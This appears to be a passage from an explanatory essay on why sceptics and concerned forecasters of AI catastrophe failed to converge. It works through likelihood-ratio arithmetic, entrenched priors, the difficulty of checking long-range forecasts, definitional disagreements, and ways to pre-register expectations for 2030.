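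With such different starting points, two people can give an argument the same weight and end up further apart. Suppose the median sceptic, at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant, at 25%, both give a new argument for expecting catastrophe a likelihood ratio of 6. The sceptic's estimate rises to 0.6% and the concerned participant's to 67%, so the gap between them grows from about 25 percentage points to 66. Raising the sceptic's estimate to 20% would take arguments with a combined likelihood ratio of about 250.

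So the failure to converge doesn't by itself show that anyone was unreasonable. Two open-minded people this far apart would need an enormous amount of evidence to agree, and eight weeks of discussion about an unprecedented event could hardly provide it. But the calculation takes the starting estimates as given. If people reached those estimates through one-sided searches years earlier, they may have been entrenched before the project began, and neither study could detect that.

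Both problems were worse because the answers were hard to check. When a forecast concerns an event decades away, the outcome comes too late to correct a mistaken assumption or expose a biased search for evidence. Participants in the tournament agreed much more about near-term AI developments, where they knew they would soon find out who was right. Some of that agreement may have existed before they started talking, so this doesn't prove that the prospect of being checked brought them together.

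On the present evidence, different assumptions about a question nobody can yet check are enough to explain most of the result. Entrenchment may have contributed, but weeks of argument are a poor test for it, because someone with a firm prior and someone who refuses to change their mind will behave much the same. They should behave differently when a forecast they relied on fails. A superforecaster whose low estimate depended on slow AI progress should now raise it, though perhaps only to about 1%. Someone whose high estimate depended on AI developing a dangerous ability by 2030 should lower it if the ability doesn't appear. Anyone who instead keeps the old number and finds a new reason for it is starting from the conclusion and looking for arguments to support it.

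### What scrutiny can correct now

Claims about existing systems are the easiest to correct. Reviewers with access to the records can find out what a model did in a test, how often, and whether the safeguards were working. They can also say that a conclusion goes beyond the evidence, as METR did in both reviews, without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe.

Discussion can also expose inconsistent estimates. One tournament participant recalled forecasters who thought an event more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050, even though anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. A critic can ask someone who gives a 5% chance of extinction whether they would also accept a one in 20 chance. If that sounds much too high to them, they don't yet have a settled estimate.

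Some apparent disagreements are about definitions. Two people may give estimates of 20% and 2% because one is thinking of AI taking power and the other of human extinction. The adversarial collaboration found much agreement by asking about more outcomes and a longer period. Opponents can do the same in an afternoon if they write down what would count as a catastrophe, and by what date, before they argue about how likely it is.

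The two sides can also agree on what they expect to see by 2030 and how each possible result should change their estimates. If they write this down beforehand, neither side can later dismiss an inconvenient result as irrelevant. They will find it much harder to settle how far to trust an argument with several theoretical steps, or whether the arrival of humans among other large mammals is a good model for the arrival of advanced AI. Even with 80 hours available and a fair understanding of each other's case, people still disagreed on both questions.
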